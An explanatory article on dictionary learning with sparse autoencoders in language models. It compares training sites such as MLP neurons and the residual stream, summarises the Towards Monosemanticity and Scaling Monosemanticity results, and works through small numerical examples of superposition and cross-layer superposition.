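# Dictionary learning on MLP neurons and on the residual stream of language models

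## What can a dictionary be trained on inside a transformer?

Dictionary learning describes a neural network's internal activity as a sum of a few recognisable parts. Interpretability researchers, who study how trained networks arrive at their outputs, apply it to language models because the obvious parts of these models are hard to interpret. A language model computes with vectors, lists of hundreds or thousands of numbers, and a single number rarely represents a single thing. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton et al., 2023) describes one unit of a small model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Researchers call such a unit polysemantic. The review *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., 2025) reports the same problem in attention heads, another natural candidate for a basic part.

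A dictionary here is a long list of directions learned from data, usually many more directions than the vector has entries. A dictionary is good if a weighted sum of just a few directions comes close to any vector the model produces, and if a person can say what each direction stands for. Whoever trains one must first choose the site, which is the place in the model where they collect the vectors. Bricken and colleagues used the MLP neurons of a one-layer model, while Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, used the residual stream halfway through Claude 3 Sonnet, a production model from Anthropic. MLP neurons and the residual stream are both parts of the transformer, the architecture behind most language models.

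### One token through one block

A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a vector for each token, called its embedding. The vectors then pass through a stack of blocks, each made of an attention layer followed by a multilayer perceptron (MLP) layer. After the last block, a matrix turns each vector into a score for every possible next token.

The running vector that belongs to one token is its residual stream. Call it $r_t$ for the token at position $t$, and call its width $d$. In the one-layer model of Bricken and colleagues $d$ is 128; in large models it can reach the tens of thousands. Following the form in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (2024), one block makes two updates:

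$$r_t^{\text{mid}} = r_t + \sum_h \text{attn}_h(r_1, \dots, r_t)$$

$$r_t^{\text{out}} = r_t^{\text{mid}} + W_{\text{out}}\,\sigma\!\left(W_{\text{in}}\, r_t^{\text{mid}}\right)$$

The first line is attention. Each attention head $h$ assigns weights to the current token and all earlier ones, mixes information from their residual streams in those proportions, and adds the result to the current token's stream. Only this step moves information between tokens. The MLP processes each position independently, as *Where Is Uncertainty Observed* (2026) states.

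The second line is the MLP, which has three stages. The matrix $W_{\text{in}}$ expands the stream vector, typically to four times its length. A nonlinearity $\sigma$ then acts on each entry of the long vector separately; the simplest choice, ReLU, replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. The resulting entries are the MLP neurons. Finally, $W_{\text{out}}$ projects the long vector back to width $d$, and the block adds the result to the stream. Newer models such as Llama 3 have a gated MLP, which multiplies two expanded vectors entry by entry, but the neurons are still the entries of the long vector just before it is projected back to width $d$.

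Both equations leave out bias terms and the normalisation that rescales the stream before each layer. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) show in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* that nearly all of the normalisation can be folded into the neighbouring weights.

Each layer only adds to the residual stream, so the stream after any block equals the embedding plus everything the layers have added so far. The stream does no processing of its own, and it is the only channel between layers. It is also narrow relative to the number of neurons that communicate through it. Elhage and colleagues count 100 times as many neurons in the first half of a 50-layer model as the stream has dimensions, and the same number in the second half.

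### The sites on this path

Four vectors along the path have served as targets for dictionaries. The third column gives their widths in the one-layer model.

| Site | Position in the block | Width there | Nonlinearity on each entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention output | Sum over heads, before the addition | 128 | No |
| MLP neurons | After $\sigma$, before $W_{\text{out}}$ | 512 | Yes |
| MLP output | After $W_{\text{out}}$, before the addition | 128 | No |
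| Residual stream | After the addition | 128 | No |

The two MLP rows are easy to confuse because papers use "dictionary for the MLP" for both. In the work of Bricken and colleagues, it means a dictionary on the neurons. In *Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2024), a public collection of dictionaries for Google's Gemma 2 models, it means a dictionary on the MLP output. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, point out that earlier comparisons between "neurons" and learned features had used the coordinates of the MLP output as the neurons.

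Since $W_{\text{out}}$ maps 512 numbers to 128, it sends a space of at least 384 dimensions to zero. Two patterns of neuron activity can therefore differ a great deal and still add the same vector to the residual stream. A dictionary trained on the neurons has to account for both patterns, while one trained on the MLP output receives the same vector in both cases.

"Attention output" can also mean different things. Lieberum and colleagues take it one step earlier than the table does, using the heads' concatenated results before the last matrix of the attention layer is applied. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) does the same for the Gemma 3 models. Its dictionaries cover the attention output, MLP output and residual stream in every layer, but not the neurons.

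### Which coordinates mean something

A basis is the set of axes used to write down a vector's entries. In their 2021 framework paper, Elhage and colleagues call a basis privileged when something in the architecture encourages features to line up with its axes. MLP neurons have a privileged basis, but the residual stream, to a first approximation, does not.

There is no reason to expect a single coordinate of the residual stream, such as entry 57, to mean anything in particular, because nothing in the architecture favours one rotation of the coordinates over another. For any rotation $R$, we can replace every stream vector $r$ with $Rr$ and adjust the weights to match. Each matrix $W$ that takes the stream as input becomes $WR^{\top}$, where $R^{\top}$ undoes the rotation, and each matrix that adds to the stream becomes $RW$. The MLP then computes $W_{\text{in}}R^{\top}Rr = W_{\text{in}}r$.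 Every neuron value and every prediction stays the same, although the coordinates of the stream now hold different numbers.

The same trick fails on the neurons, because a nonlinearity that works entry by entry does not commute with rotation. ReLU turns the vector $(1, -1)$ into $(1, 0)$. Rotate $(1, -1)$ by 45 degrees first and it becomes $(\sqrt{2}, 0)$, which ReLU leaves alone; rotating back gives $(1, -1)$ again. The answer depends on the axes, and that makes the axes special. (In trained models the coordinates of the stream turn out to be somewhat special after all, as Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023), in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, measured.)

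A privileged basis makes it meaningful to ask what a single neuron responds to, though it does not guarantee that the neuron will be interpretable. At the other three sites, the interesting directions have to be found by some other means.

### Superposition

Neurons can be polysemantic even though the architecture encourages features to line up with them. The leading explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that a layer represents more features than it has dimensions. Under this hypothesis, each feature has its own direction, and the directions are nearly, but not exactly, at right angles. A space of $d$ dimensions has room for only $d$ directions at exact right angles, but it has room for far more if small overlaps are tolerable.

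Overlapping features interfere with each other, since one active feature makes its neighbours look slightly active as well. This interference stays low when features are sparse (absent from most inputs), because two overlapping features then seldom occur together. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, showed the effect in networks small enough to inspect completely. They trained a network to pass five artificial features through two dimensions and recover them with a ReLU at the end. When the features were always active, the network kept the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the other three. As the features became sparser, it began to store the others too, in overlapping directions. In similar experiments, networks without the ReLU never stored extra features this way, however sparse the features were.

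Those experiments had a known list of true features to check against. Nobody has such a list for a language model, so superposition remains a hypothesis there, though a widely held one. Superposition does not depend on a privileged basis, so the residual stream can hold more features than it has dimensions, just as a layer of neurons can. Dictionary learning is therefore reasonable to try at any of the four sites.

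### The sparse autoencoder

If activations really are sparse sums of many directions, the task is to recover the directions from the activations alone. The usual tool is the sparse autoencoder, or SAE, a network of two layers. The first, the encoder, takes an activation vector $x$ from the chosen site and computes a long list $f$ of non-negative numbers, most of them zero. The second, the decoder, tries to rebuild $x$ from that list. In the version of Bricken and colleagues:

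$$f = \text{ReLU}\!\left(W_e(x - b_d) + b_e\right) \qquad\qquad \hat{x} = W_d f + b_d$$

Each entry of $f$ is the activation of one latent, and the corresponding column of $W_d$ is that latent's direction. The word "latent" comes from Lieberum and colleagues, who wanted to distinguish the directions an SAE learns from the features the model is thought to contain. The bias $b_d$ shifts the origin, and $b_e$ sets how strong a match must be before a latent becomes active.

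Training adjusts the weights to make the following loss small, on average over a very large number of activation vectors (eight billion, in the one-layer study):

$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i$$

The first term penalizes reconstruction error. The second, the L1 penalty, penalizes feature activations, and the constant $\lambda$ sets its weight relative to the first. Training could shrink the L1 penalty simply by making every $f_i$ tiny and every decoder column huge. To prevent this, Bricken and colleagues fix the length of each column at one, while Templeton and colleagues multiply each $f_i$ in the penalty by the length of its column.

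Bricken and colleagues chose an SAE over stronger algorithms for the same problem, partly because it handles very large datasets and partly because they worried that a stronger method might recover features that the model itself cannot extract. An SAE is built much like an MLP layer, so it should be about as capable of extracting features as the model is. The loss also does not depend on what later layers do with $x$, so whether the model uses a latent has to be tested separately.

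A small example that can be worked by hand has a site with three dimensions and a dictionary of five latents. The encoder uses the same directions as the decoder, $b_d$ is zero, and every entry of $b_e$ is $-0.2$. The activation to reconstruct is $x = (1.28,\ 1.54,\ 1.00)$.

| Latent | Direction | Direction · x | Activation after bias and ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0.6, 0.8, 0) | 2.0 | 1.8 |
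| 2 | (0.8, −0.6, 0) | 0.1 | 0 |
| 3 | (−0.8, 0.6, 0) | −0.1 | 0 |
| 4 | (0, 0, 1) | 1.0 | 0.8 |
| 5 | (0, 0, −1) | −1.0 | 0 |

The decoder adds the contributions of the two active latents: $1.8 \times (0.6, 0.8, 0) + 0.8 \times (0, 0, 1) = (1.08,\ 1.44,\ 0.80)$. The error is $(0.20,\ 0.10,\ 0.20)$, with squared length 0.09. With $\lambda = 0.4$, the penalty is $0.4 \times 2.6 = 1.04$, so the loss is 1.13. If the biases in $b_e$ were zero, latents 1, 2 and 4 would reconstruct $x$ perfectly, but the loss would be $0.4 \times 3.1 = 1.24$. Training therefore favors the less accurate reconstruction, in which latent 2 is inactive.

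The example also shows superposition, since it has five directions in three dimensions. Latents 2 and 3 point in opposite directions, an arrangement that also emerged during training in the toy networks of Elhage and colleagues. It works as long as the two are rarely present at once, because at equal strength they would cancel and leave no trace of either in $x$.

Latents 1 and 4 are the right ones, but the L1 penalty has shrunk their activations from 2.0 and 1.0 to 1.8 and 0.8, because it grows with the size of each activation. Later designs separate the choice of which latents are active from the size of their activations. Lieberum and colleagues penalize the number of active latents and use an activation function called JumpReLU, which sets anything below a learned threshold to zero and passes the rest unchanged. With a threshold of 0.2 and no bias, the same two latents would keep their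 full values and the squared error would fall from 0.09 to 0.01.

### Measuring a dictionary

Reports on trained dictionaries often give three numbers. One is L0, the average number of latents active on a token. L0 is two for the single vector in the example, and it was below 300 for the Claude 3 Sonnet dictionaries, which had as many as 34 million latents.

Variance explained measures how well the SAE reconstructs the activations. It is calculated by dividing the SAE's mean squared error by the mean squared error from always guessing the average activation, then subtracting the result from one. If guessing the average gives an error of 0.90 and the SAE's error is 0.09, the SAE explains 90 percent of the variance. Templeton and colleagues report at least 65 percent. Errors of the same size count equally, regardless of how much they affect the model's behavior.

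Loss recovered does take the model into account. Here "loss" means the language model's own loss, a score of how badly it predicts the next token. One runs the model three times: untouched, with the activation at the site deleted (set to zero), and with the SAE's reconstruction put in its place. Then

$$\text{loss recovered} = \frac{L_{\text{deleted}} - L_{\text{SAE}}}{L_{\text{deleted}} - L_{\text{untouched}}}$$

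If a model's loss is 3.0 when untouched, 4.0 with its MLP deleted and 3.2 with the SAE, then the SAE undoes 80 percent of the increase caused by deletion. Bricken and colleagues think such percentages are overestimates, because a model with its MLP deleted is an especially poor baseline. In informal trials, they reached similarly high percentages by training a transformer from scratch with a small MLP.

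These percentages are also hard to compare across sites. Lieberum and colleagues measured how much the model's loss rises when an SAE's reconstruction replaces the original activations. The rise was consistently larger for residual-stream dictionaries than for those on MLP or attention outputs, even though the share of variance explained was about the same. They conjecture that one layer's output is usually a small part of the stream, so even a large error in it does limited harm, while an error in the stream affects everything downstream. Ablating the stream also does far more damage than ablating one layer's output, which makes the denominator of loss recovered much larger at the residual stream. A dictionary there can therefore score 95 percent and still increase the model's loss more than a dictionary on one MLP that scores 80 percent.

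## What did the 2023 study find in the MLP neurons of a one-layer model?

Bricken and colleagues chose a transformer with a single block as the simplest language model that nobody could yet explain. They trained it on 100 billion tokens of the Pile, a public text dataset. They then ran the model on 40 million passages, recorded the activations of its 512 MLP neurons at 250 tokens in each passage, and shuffled the resulting 10 billion vectors. They trained each dictionary on about eight billion of these vectors, without repeating any.

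The dictionaries ranged from 512 latents (one per neuron) to 131,072 (256 per neuron). Most of the detailed analysis concerns one run with 4,096 latents, labelled A/1. Many latents stop firing during training and never recover. Four times in the first 100,000 of a million training steps, each latent that had not fired for 12,500 steps was therefore pointed at an activation vector that the SAE was reconstructing badly.

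### Why the neurons?

A one-layer transformer without an MLP is fairly easy to analyse. Once the attention weights are fixed, everything else is matrix multiplication, so one can multiply the matrices together and see how each input token affects each output token without examining the hidden vectors. This doesn't work with an MLP because its ReLU is nonlinear. Bricken and colleagues describe the neuron activations as the ones they could not avoid decomposing.

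The residual stream after the block did not have this problem, because in this model it feeds only the final normalisation and the matrix that produces a score for each token. Every direction in the stream therefore has a fixed meaning, given by the tokens it makes more or less likely.

The 2023 study also reports an earlier attempt to remove superposition by training models in which only one neuron fires at a time, but the neurons stayed polysemantic. A toy case shows why. Suppose four contexts, A to D, are equally common, each has its own correct next token, and the model has one neuron, which is either on or off. If the neuron fires only in context A, the model predicts perfectly there but has to guess among three tokens the rest of the time, for an average loss of $\tfrac{3}{4}\ln 3 \approx 0.82$. If it fires in both A and B, the model always has to guess between two tokens, and the loss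 is $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$. Training therefore favours the neuron that fires in two contexts, so a polysemantic neuron is not, on its own, proof of superposition.

### The Arabic-script feature, step by step

One latent in A/1 fires on text in Arabic script, whether the language is Arabic, Farsi or Urdu. To test this description, the authors needed a way to recognise Arabic script without consulting the model. They gave each string $s$ a score, which Bayes' rule puts in a convenient form:

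$$\log\frac{P(s \mid \text{Arabic})}{P(s)} = \log\frac{P(\text{Arabic} \mid s)}{P(\text{Arabic})}$$

The probability $P(\text{Arabic} \mid s)$ is 1 if every character in the string belongs to the Unicode ranges for Arabic script, and $10^{-10}$ otherwise. Arabic script makes up 0.13 percent of the training tokens. With this base rate, a purely Arabic string scores about 6.6 and any other string about −16.4. A token's score is the highest score among the strings that end with it.

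Of the tokens on which the Arabic-script feature is active, 81 percent are in Arabic script, about 600 times the base rate. The share rises with the strength of the activation, from 25 percent where the feature is barely active to 98 percent where its activation exceeds 5. Towards Monosemanticity suggests one possible reason for the weak activations on other text, which is that a learned direction may lie at a slight angle to the ideal one.

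The feature does not fire on quite all Arabic script. Over 40 million tokens, its activation has a correlation of 0.74 with the score (with negative scores set to zero). Some of the text it does not fire on activates other features instead. For example, a different Arabic feature fires on several instances of the prefix "al-", the Arabic definite article, where this one does not. Where the tokenizer splits a character in two, this feature fires on the second half and another fires on the first.

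**What does it do to the output?** The authors estimate this from the weights alone. If $d_i$ is the feature's direction in the space of neurons, its effect on the score of every possible next token is approximately

$$w_i = W_U\, L\, \pi\, W_{\text{out}}\, d_i$$

From right to left, $W_{\text{out}}$ maps the direction into the residual stream, $\pi$ and $L$ approximate the final normalisation (one removes the mean, the other rescales), and $W_U$ converts the result into token scores (logits). The entries of $w_i$ are the feature's logit weights. Adding the same constant to every logit leaves the model's probabilities unchanged, so the authors shift the weights to give them a median of zero. For the Arabic feature, most weights lie near zero, but a small separate group lies far above it. The weights in this group belong to Arabic characters and the fragments from which the tokenizer builds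 them.

The weights could be misleading if, for example, the feature only fired where other parts of the model had already ruled those tokens out, so the researchers intervened in the running model. To ablate the feature, they subtracted its contribution, $f_i d_i$, from the neuron activations at every token and let the model finish its computation. In one short Arabic passage, this made the model worse at predicting every token in Arabic script and better at predicting a full stop. They also fixed the feature at the highest value they had observed while the model continued the sequence "1,2,3,4,5,6,7,8,9,10", and the model produced Arabic text.

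The Arabic feature does not appear to correspond to any single neuron. Only one neuron had any Arabic among the 20 texts that activate it most strongly, and only in one of those texts. The feature's direction gives a weight of at least 0.1, positive or negative, to 27 neurons, and the three weights largest in magnitude are all negative. The neuron whose activity correlates most with the feature responds to a mixture of non-English languages. In a comment published with the paper, Neel Nanda, an outside researcher who repeated the experiment on another one-layer model, reports that the pattern holds more widely. Only about 8 percent of his features could be reduced to ten neurons or fewer.

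### Why were these tests so clean?

The authors ran the same tests on three more features. The table includes Base64, a way of writing binary data as ordinary letters, digits and two symbols.

| Feature | Correlation with its score | Most closely correlated neuron |
|---|---|---|
| Arabic script | 0.74 | Mixture of non-English languages |
| DNA sequences | 0.80 | DNA is a tiny part of what activates it |
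| Hebrew script | 0.55 | The same neuron as for Arabic |
| Base64 | 0.38 | Also code, HTML labels and parts of URLs |

All four contexts can be defined in terms of characters, so a short program can label millions of tokens. A low correlation can still result from errors in the program's labels. The DNA score misses "TGG AGT" because of the space, while the feature correctly fires on it. The base64 score also picks out hexadecimal numbers, for which the dictionary has a separate feature. Most features have no such program. Bricken and colleagues say they chose these four because they were easy to analyse, and give fantasy games as an example of a subject that would be hard to define this way.

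The model's shallowness helped just as much. If $r^{\text{mid}}$ is the stream before the MLP and $e$ is the part of the neuron activity that the dictionary fails to reconstruct, then

$$\text{logits} \approx W_U L \pi \left( r^{\text{mid}} + W_{\text{out}}(b_d + e) \right) + \sum_i f_i\, w_i$$

In a one-layer model, each feature adds a fixed list of numbers to the logits, in proportion to its activation. Apart from the rescaling in the final normalisation, this effect does not depend on what else is active. The list therefore describes everything the feature does, and researchers can check it directly by ablating the feature or pinning its activation. In a deeper model, later layers can transform a feature's contribution differently depending on the context. The authors admit that for deeper models they have no watertight argument even for the modest claim that larger activations have larger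 effects.

The researchers also noted that a model whose output is linear in its neurons is more likely to use linear features, which could mean that "our results are less likely to generalize to multilayer models". They were reassured by other groups' success with SAEs on deeper models, but much of that success was outside the MLP neurons. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023), the main parallel study, worked chiefly on the residual stream and reported "mixed success" on MLPs. Many of the MLP features were easier to interpret than neurons, but outside the early layers many latents never fired. In a dictionary with twice as many latents as neurons, sometimes fewer than half the latents were active enough to rate.

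### Rating features against neurons

Four hand-picked features say little about the other 4,092. For a broader test, one of the authors, Adam Jermyn, rated 162 features and neurons without knowing which were which. A neuron can appear to have one meaning if one looks only at the texts that excite it most, so Jermyn also rated examples from weaker levels of activation, 412 groups of examples in all. The scale ran to 14 points and covered confidence in the interpretation, how specific it was, and how well it fitted both the activations and the logit weights. The median score was 12 for features and 0 for neurons. A score of 0 meant that Jermyn could not even form a hypothesis. (Later work disputes that neurons are so opaque, among it *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025).)

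The authors then automated the process with Claude 2, an Anthropic language model. Claude read 49 examples of a feature's behaviour and wrote a short explanation. In a new conversation, given only the explanation, it predicted how strongly the feature would fire on the tokens of 60 new examples. These predictions were clearly more accurate for features than for neurons.

A control experiment weakens this result. The researchers shuffled the entries of each weight matrix in the trained model, which destroyed whatever the model had learned, and trained a dictionary on the neurons of the scrambled model. Its latents had a higher median score on Claude's activation test than the real features did. Many of these latents fire on a single token wherever it occurs, which makes them trivial to explain. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) found a similar problem across many sizes of the open Pythia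 models. Their paper, *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, reports that dictionaries for random and trained networks often get similar scores.

Tests that involve the model's output are harder to pass by accident, since the SAE has no access to the output during training. In one such test, Claude received an explanation of a feature and a list of tokens, half of them strongly promoted by the feature and half random, and judged which could plausibly come next. Its median accuracy was 74 percent for features, 53 percent for neurons and 50 percent, equal to chance, for features from the scrambled model. Jermyn also rated the real features higher than the scrambled ones, in part because the scale gave points for sensible logit weights. These two results are better evidence than the activation test that the features reflect the model and not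 just the text it processes.

### How much of the layer do the features cover?

Replacing the neuron activations with the reconstruction from A/1 recovers 79 percent of the increase in loss that deleting the MLP would cause. The largest dictionary, with 32 times as many latents, recovers 94.5 percent. *Towards Monosemanticity* warns that deleting the MLP is a weak baseline and that each further gain in loss recovered may require many more features than the last. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) attributes part of the shortfall to shrinkage from the L1 penalty used in training. A penalty that spared strong activations recovered more of the loss for the same number of active latents, but it produced many latents that fired very often and were much harder to interpret.

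None of this measures what share of the model's true features a dictionary has found, if a fixed set of true features exists. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues tested SAEs on artificial data with known features, and the SAEs recovered only 9 percent of those features.

A feature's density is the fraction of tokens on which it fires. In the one-layer study, densities typically range from one token in a thousand to one in a million. Of the 4,096 latents in A/1, 168 never fired in a sample of 100 million tokens, and another 292 fired on fewer than one token in a million. The ratings exclude both groups, so they describe only the remaining 89 percent.

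A histogram of latent densities often has two peaks. In one run, they were near one token in 100,000 and one in ten million. By the authors' informal count, almost all the latents in the denser group were interpretable, and almost none in the sparser group were. Anthropic later found that the sparse group was also a product of training, because the L1 penalty was suppressing these latents before they had found a useful direction. In very wide dictionaries, most latents ended up in the sparse group. The size of the largest dictionary, 131,072 latents, is therefore a poor estimate of how many features the 512 neurons hold, although larger dictionaries did keep revealing new and rarer features.

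### One word, many features

The authors expected to find features for contexts, such as DNA or base64. They did not expect so many features for one particular token in one particular context. One of the larger dictionaries has over a hundred features that respond mainly to the word "the". The smallest dictionary has a single feature for "the" in mathematical prose, and a dictionary of 16,384 latents has several, each with its own predictions:

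| Context of "the" | Latents in dictionary | Next words it makes more likely |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematical prose | 512 | denominator, remainder, theorem |
| Machine learning | 16,384 | dataset, classifier |
| Abstract algebra and topology | 16,384 | quotient, subgroup |
| Gravitation and field theory | 16,384 | gauge, Lagrangian, spacetime |

One feature in a small dictionary can become several in a larger one, which Bricken and colleagues call feature splitting. For example, the smallest dictionary has one base64 feature, while the larger A/1 has three. One fires mostly on letters. Another fires on digits and is much less likely to predict a digit next, because the tokenizer would have merged two adjacent digits into one token. The researchers could not explain the third until they decoded the strings that activated it and found ordinary text.

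The model itself may treat "the" in physics as a unit, or it may represent "the" and physics separately, with the SAE merging them. A single unit could sharpen the model's predictions. With separate features, the logits are a sum, so "Lagrangian" gets a boost from physics after every word in a physics text and a boost from "the" in any text, but nothing extra when the two coincide. A feature for the combination can supply that extra boost. An MLP is well suited to detecting such combinations, and in a one-layer model it is also the last step before the output.

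The SAE's training penalty also favors merging them. Suppose "the" and physics have directions $u$ and $v$ at right angles, both active at strength 1. Two latents reconstruct $u + v$ at a penalty of $2\lambda$. One latent with direction $(u+v)/\sqrt{2}$ and activation $\sqrt{2}$ reconstructs the same vector at a penalty of about $1.41\lambda$. Its effect on the logits would also be the same, so the words in the table can't show whether the model itself combines the features. Bricken and colleagues think the model does use combined features to some extent. Clarke, Bhatnagar and Bloom instead stress that SAEs are biased towards using one latent per combination, even where the model builds the combination from parts.

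Each feature in this model can be described both by the text that activates it and by the tokens it promotes, because the MLP is so close to the output. Some features promote tokens that activate other features. In names such as ARRAY_MAX_VALUE, one feature fires on words in capitals and another on underscores. Each promotes tokens that activate the other, so the two alternate as the model generates text. "Towards Monosemanticity" compares such groups to finite-state automata, simple machines that move between a fixed set of states. The features in a group affect each other through the generated text, not through any connection inside the model.

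Bricken and colleagues drew seven conclusions from the study:

1. Sparse autoencoders extract features that come much closer to having a single meaning than neurons do.
2. Some of these features are effectively invisible in individual neurons. Hebrew text, for example, appears among the top examples of no neuron.
3. Activating a feature artificially steers the text that the model generates.
4. Dictionaries for different models contain mostly similar features, which resemble one another more than they resemble their own model's neurons.
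5. Features split into families of more specific features as the dictionary grows.
6. Just 512 neurons can represent tens of thousands of features.
7. Features connect through the generated text into systems that resemble finite-state automata.

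## Why did later work train on the residual stream?

Anthropic's team decomposed MLP neurons in October 2023 and the residual stream of Claude 3 Sonnet in May 2024, but other researchers had applied dictionary learning to the residual stream before either. In *Transformer visualization via dictionary learning* (2021), Yun, Chen and colleagues pooled the vectors leaving every layer of BERT, a 12-layer language model, and fitted one dictionary to all of them. They expected directions from early layers to persist in later ones because each layer only adds to the vector it receives.

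One of the directions Yun and colleagues found responds to the word "left". At layer 0, it is about as active when "left" is an adjective or noun as when it is a verb. By layer 4, its activation nearly separates the two uses. A classifier using only this activation to identify the verb reached an F1 score (a measure that counts both misses and false alarms) of 96.5 percent, compared with 96.3 percent for a copy of BERT fine-tuned to label parts of speech. Yun and colleagues write that such a dictionary typically has more directions than the vector has entries, but Bricken and colleagues describe Yun and colleagues' dictionary as having fewer.

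In 2023 Logan Smith, an independent researcher, trained a sparse autoencoder on one MLP layer of a six-layer model, then moved on to the same model's residual stream. Smith also co-authored *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, which focused mainly on the residual stream. The one-layer paper mentions the residual stream as a possible target, along with several vectors inside the attention heads.

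Anthropic's own team was late to train on the residual stream. In January 2024 Anthropic described a dictionary for an eight-layer model, still trained on MLP activations, and in the same notes it called the residual stream "less natural" to analyse because it has no privileged basis. Four months later the team had changed its mind, at least in practice. The Sonnet paper's contributions list credits Hoagy Cunningham, the first author of the parallel 2023 study, with "de-risking" the residual stream as a replacement for MLP neurons in Sonnet's architecture.

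### The Sonnet dictionaries

Templeton and colleagues trained three SAEs on the residual stream halfway through the model. They counted a latent as dead if it never fired in a sample of ten million tokens.

| Latents | Dead | Live (approximate) |
|---|---|---|
| 1,048,576 | 2% | 1.0 million |
| 4,194,304 | 35% | 2.7 million |
| 33,554,432 | 65% | 11.7 million |

For each of the three dictionaries, fewer than 300 latents were active on an average token, and the reconstruction explained at least 65 percent of the variance. The largest dictionary has eight times as many latents as the middle one but only about four times as many live ones. Some of the "dead" latents may represent something that occurs less than once in ten million tokens. The training text resembled part of Sonnet's pretraining data and contained no images and no conversations in the format Anthropic uses to fine-tune its models.

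The paper gives three reasons for this location. The residual stream is narrower than the MLP layer, so an SAE takes less compute to train and run. It should also suffer less from what the paper calls cross-layer superposition. The third reason is that the researchers expected the middle of the model to contain interesting, abstract features. Only the first two reasons favor the residual stream over MLP neurons, since one could also train an SAE on the neurons of a middle layer.

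### How much does the narrower vector save?

An SAE has one encoder weight and one decoder weight for each pairing of a latent with an entry of the input vector. Leaving out the biases, which are few by comparison, this gives

$$\text{weights} \approx 2 \times \text{width} \times \text{latents}$$

Anthropic has not published Sonnet's width, so the calculation below uses 4,096, the width of the open model Llama 3.1 8B, and assumes an MLP with four times that many neurons.

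| Latents | Residual stream (4,096) | MLP neurons (16,384) | MLP output (4,096) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,048,576 | 8.6 billion | 34.4 billion | 8.6 billion |
| 33,554,432 | 275 billion | 1,100 billion | 275 billion |

The computation for each training vector grows roughly in proportion to the number of weights. With the same total computation, a team that moves from the neurons to the residual stream can therefore train about four times as many latents, or train on four times as much data.

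A dictionary for the residual stream needs fewer parameters because the stream is narrower than the MLP layer. Bricken and colleagues had estimated that a dictionary with 100 latents per neuron, for an MLP of 10,000 neurons, would need about 20 billion parameters. They thought that training such dictionaries might take more compute than training the model. If that model's residual stream is 2,500 wide, a dictionary with 100 latents per dimension needs 1.25 billion parameters, a sixteenth as many. This comparison overstates the reduction because the stream dictionary also has a quarter as many latents. The number of features worth finding presumably depends on what the model represents, not on the width of the recorded vector, so it is fairer to compare dictionaries with the same number of latents. The stream dictionary then needs a quarter as many parameters.

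Storage also grows in proportion to the width of the vectors. Lieberum and colleagues needed about 100 tebibytes of disk space for eight billion vectors from one site in a single layer of Gemma 2 9B, and would have needed about 400 tebibytes for vectors four times as wide. They could have avoided storing the vectors by running the model again for each dictionary, but they calculated that this would usually cost at least ten times as much as keeping the files for 10 to 100 days.

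The table also shows that a dictionary on the MLP output has the same number of weights as one on the residual stream, because the two vectors have the same width. The number of weights is therefore a good reason to stop training on the neurons, but not a reason to choose the residual stream over the MLP output, which is the vector that the MLP adds to the stream. That choice has to depend on what the two vectors contain.

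### Cross-layer superposition

The residual stream contains the sum of all earlier layers' outputs, while an MLP output contains only one layer's contribution. The difference matters if a model computes a single feature partly in one layer and partly in another. Templeton and colleagues believe that many features in large models are spread across layers, because training puts little pressure on a model to confine a feature to one layer. They ask whether it matters if a feature sits in the 17th or the 18th MLP layer of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, and suspect that the problem begins even in fairly small models.

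A toy case shows how this affects a dictionary. Suppose a ten-layer model has three features, F, G and H, only one of which is active at a time. Layers 3 and 4 each write half of every feature, and layer 7 adds more to F. The table shows the three coordinates involved, assuming no other layer writes to them.

| Site | F active | G active | H active |
|---|---|---|---|
| MLP output, layer 3 | (1, 0, 0) | (1, 0, 0) | (−1, 0, 0) |
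| MLP output, layer 4 | (0, 1, 0) | (0, −1, 0) | (0, 1, 0) |
| Residual stream after layer 5 | (1, 1, 0) | (1, −1, 0) | (−1, 1, 0) |
| MLP output, layer 7 | (0, 0, 1) | (0, 0, 0) | (0, 0, 0) |
| Residual stream after layer 7 | (1, 1, 1) | (1, −1, 0) | (−1, 1, 0) |

The layer 3 MLP outputs the same vector for F and G, and the layer 4 MLP outputs the same vector for F and H. A dictionary trained on either output therefore cannot have a latent for F alone, however many latents it has. Training on the neurons does not help either if the same neurons fire for F and G in layer 3, and for F and H in layer 4.

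In the residual stream after layer 5, the two halves of each feature have been added together, and the three features have three different vectors. The L1 penalty also favours one latent per feature over separate latents for its two halves, just as it favours a single latent for "the" in physics.

However, the residual stream is a sum, so it does not record what each component added. The vector (1, 1, 0) would be the same if layer 2 had written all of it, or if an attention head had copied it from an earlier token. A dictionary trained on the stream can show that F is present but not where the model computed it. In the one-layer study, the origin of a feature was known because the model had only one MLP.

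The other difficulty is that the latent for F in a dictionary after layer 5 lacks the third coordinate, which layer 7 has not yet added. Templeton and colleagues acknowledge that features partly represented in later layers "will still be impossible to properly interpret". Moving the dictionary after layer 7 would fix the toy case. In a real model, layers may keep contributing all the way up, so any site early enough to be interesting will miss some of the contributions.

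In 2024 there was little evidence that real models do this. The best published example, from Anthropic's January 2024 notes, involved a one-layer model trained to have very few active neurons. One neuron responded to three unrelated kinds of text, including "it's" and "many of". No other neuron distinguished them, yet the model's predictions suited each case. The neuron's output alone was ambiguous, like the output of layer 3 in the toy case, but the model added it to the residual stream that runs past the MLP, and the sum distinguished the three cases. The notes present this as an instance of a more general issue, cross-layer superposition.

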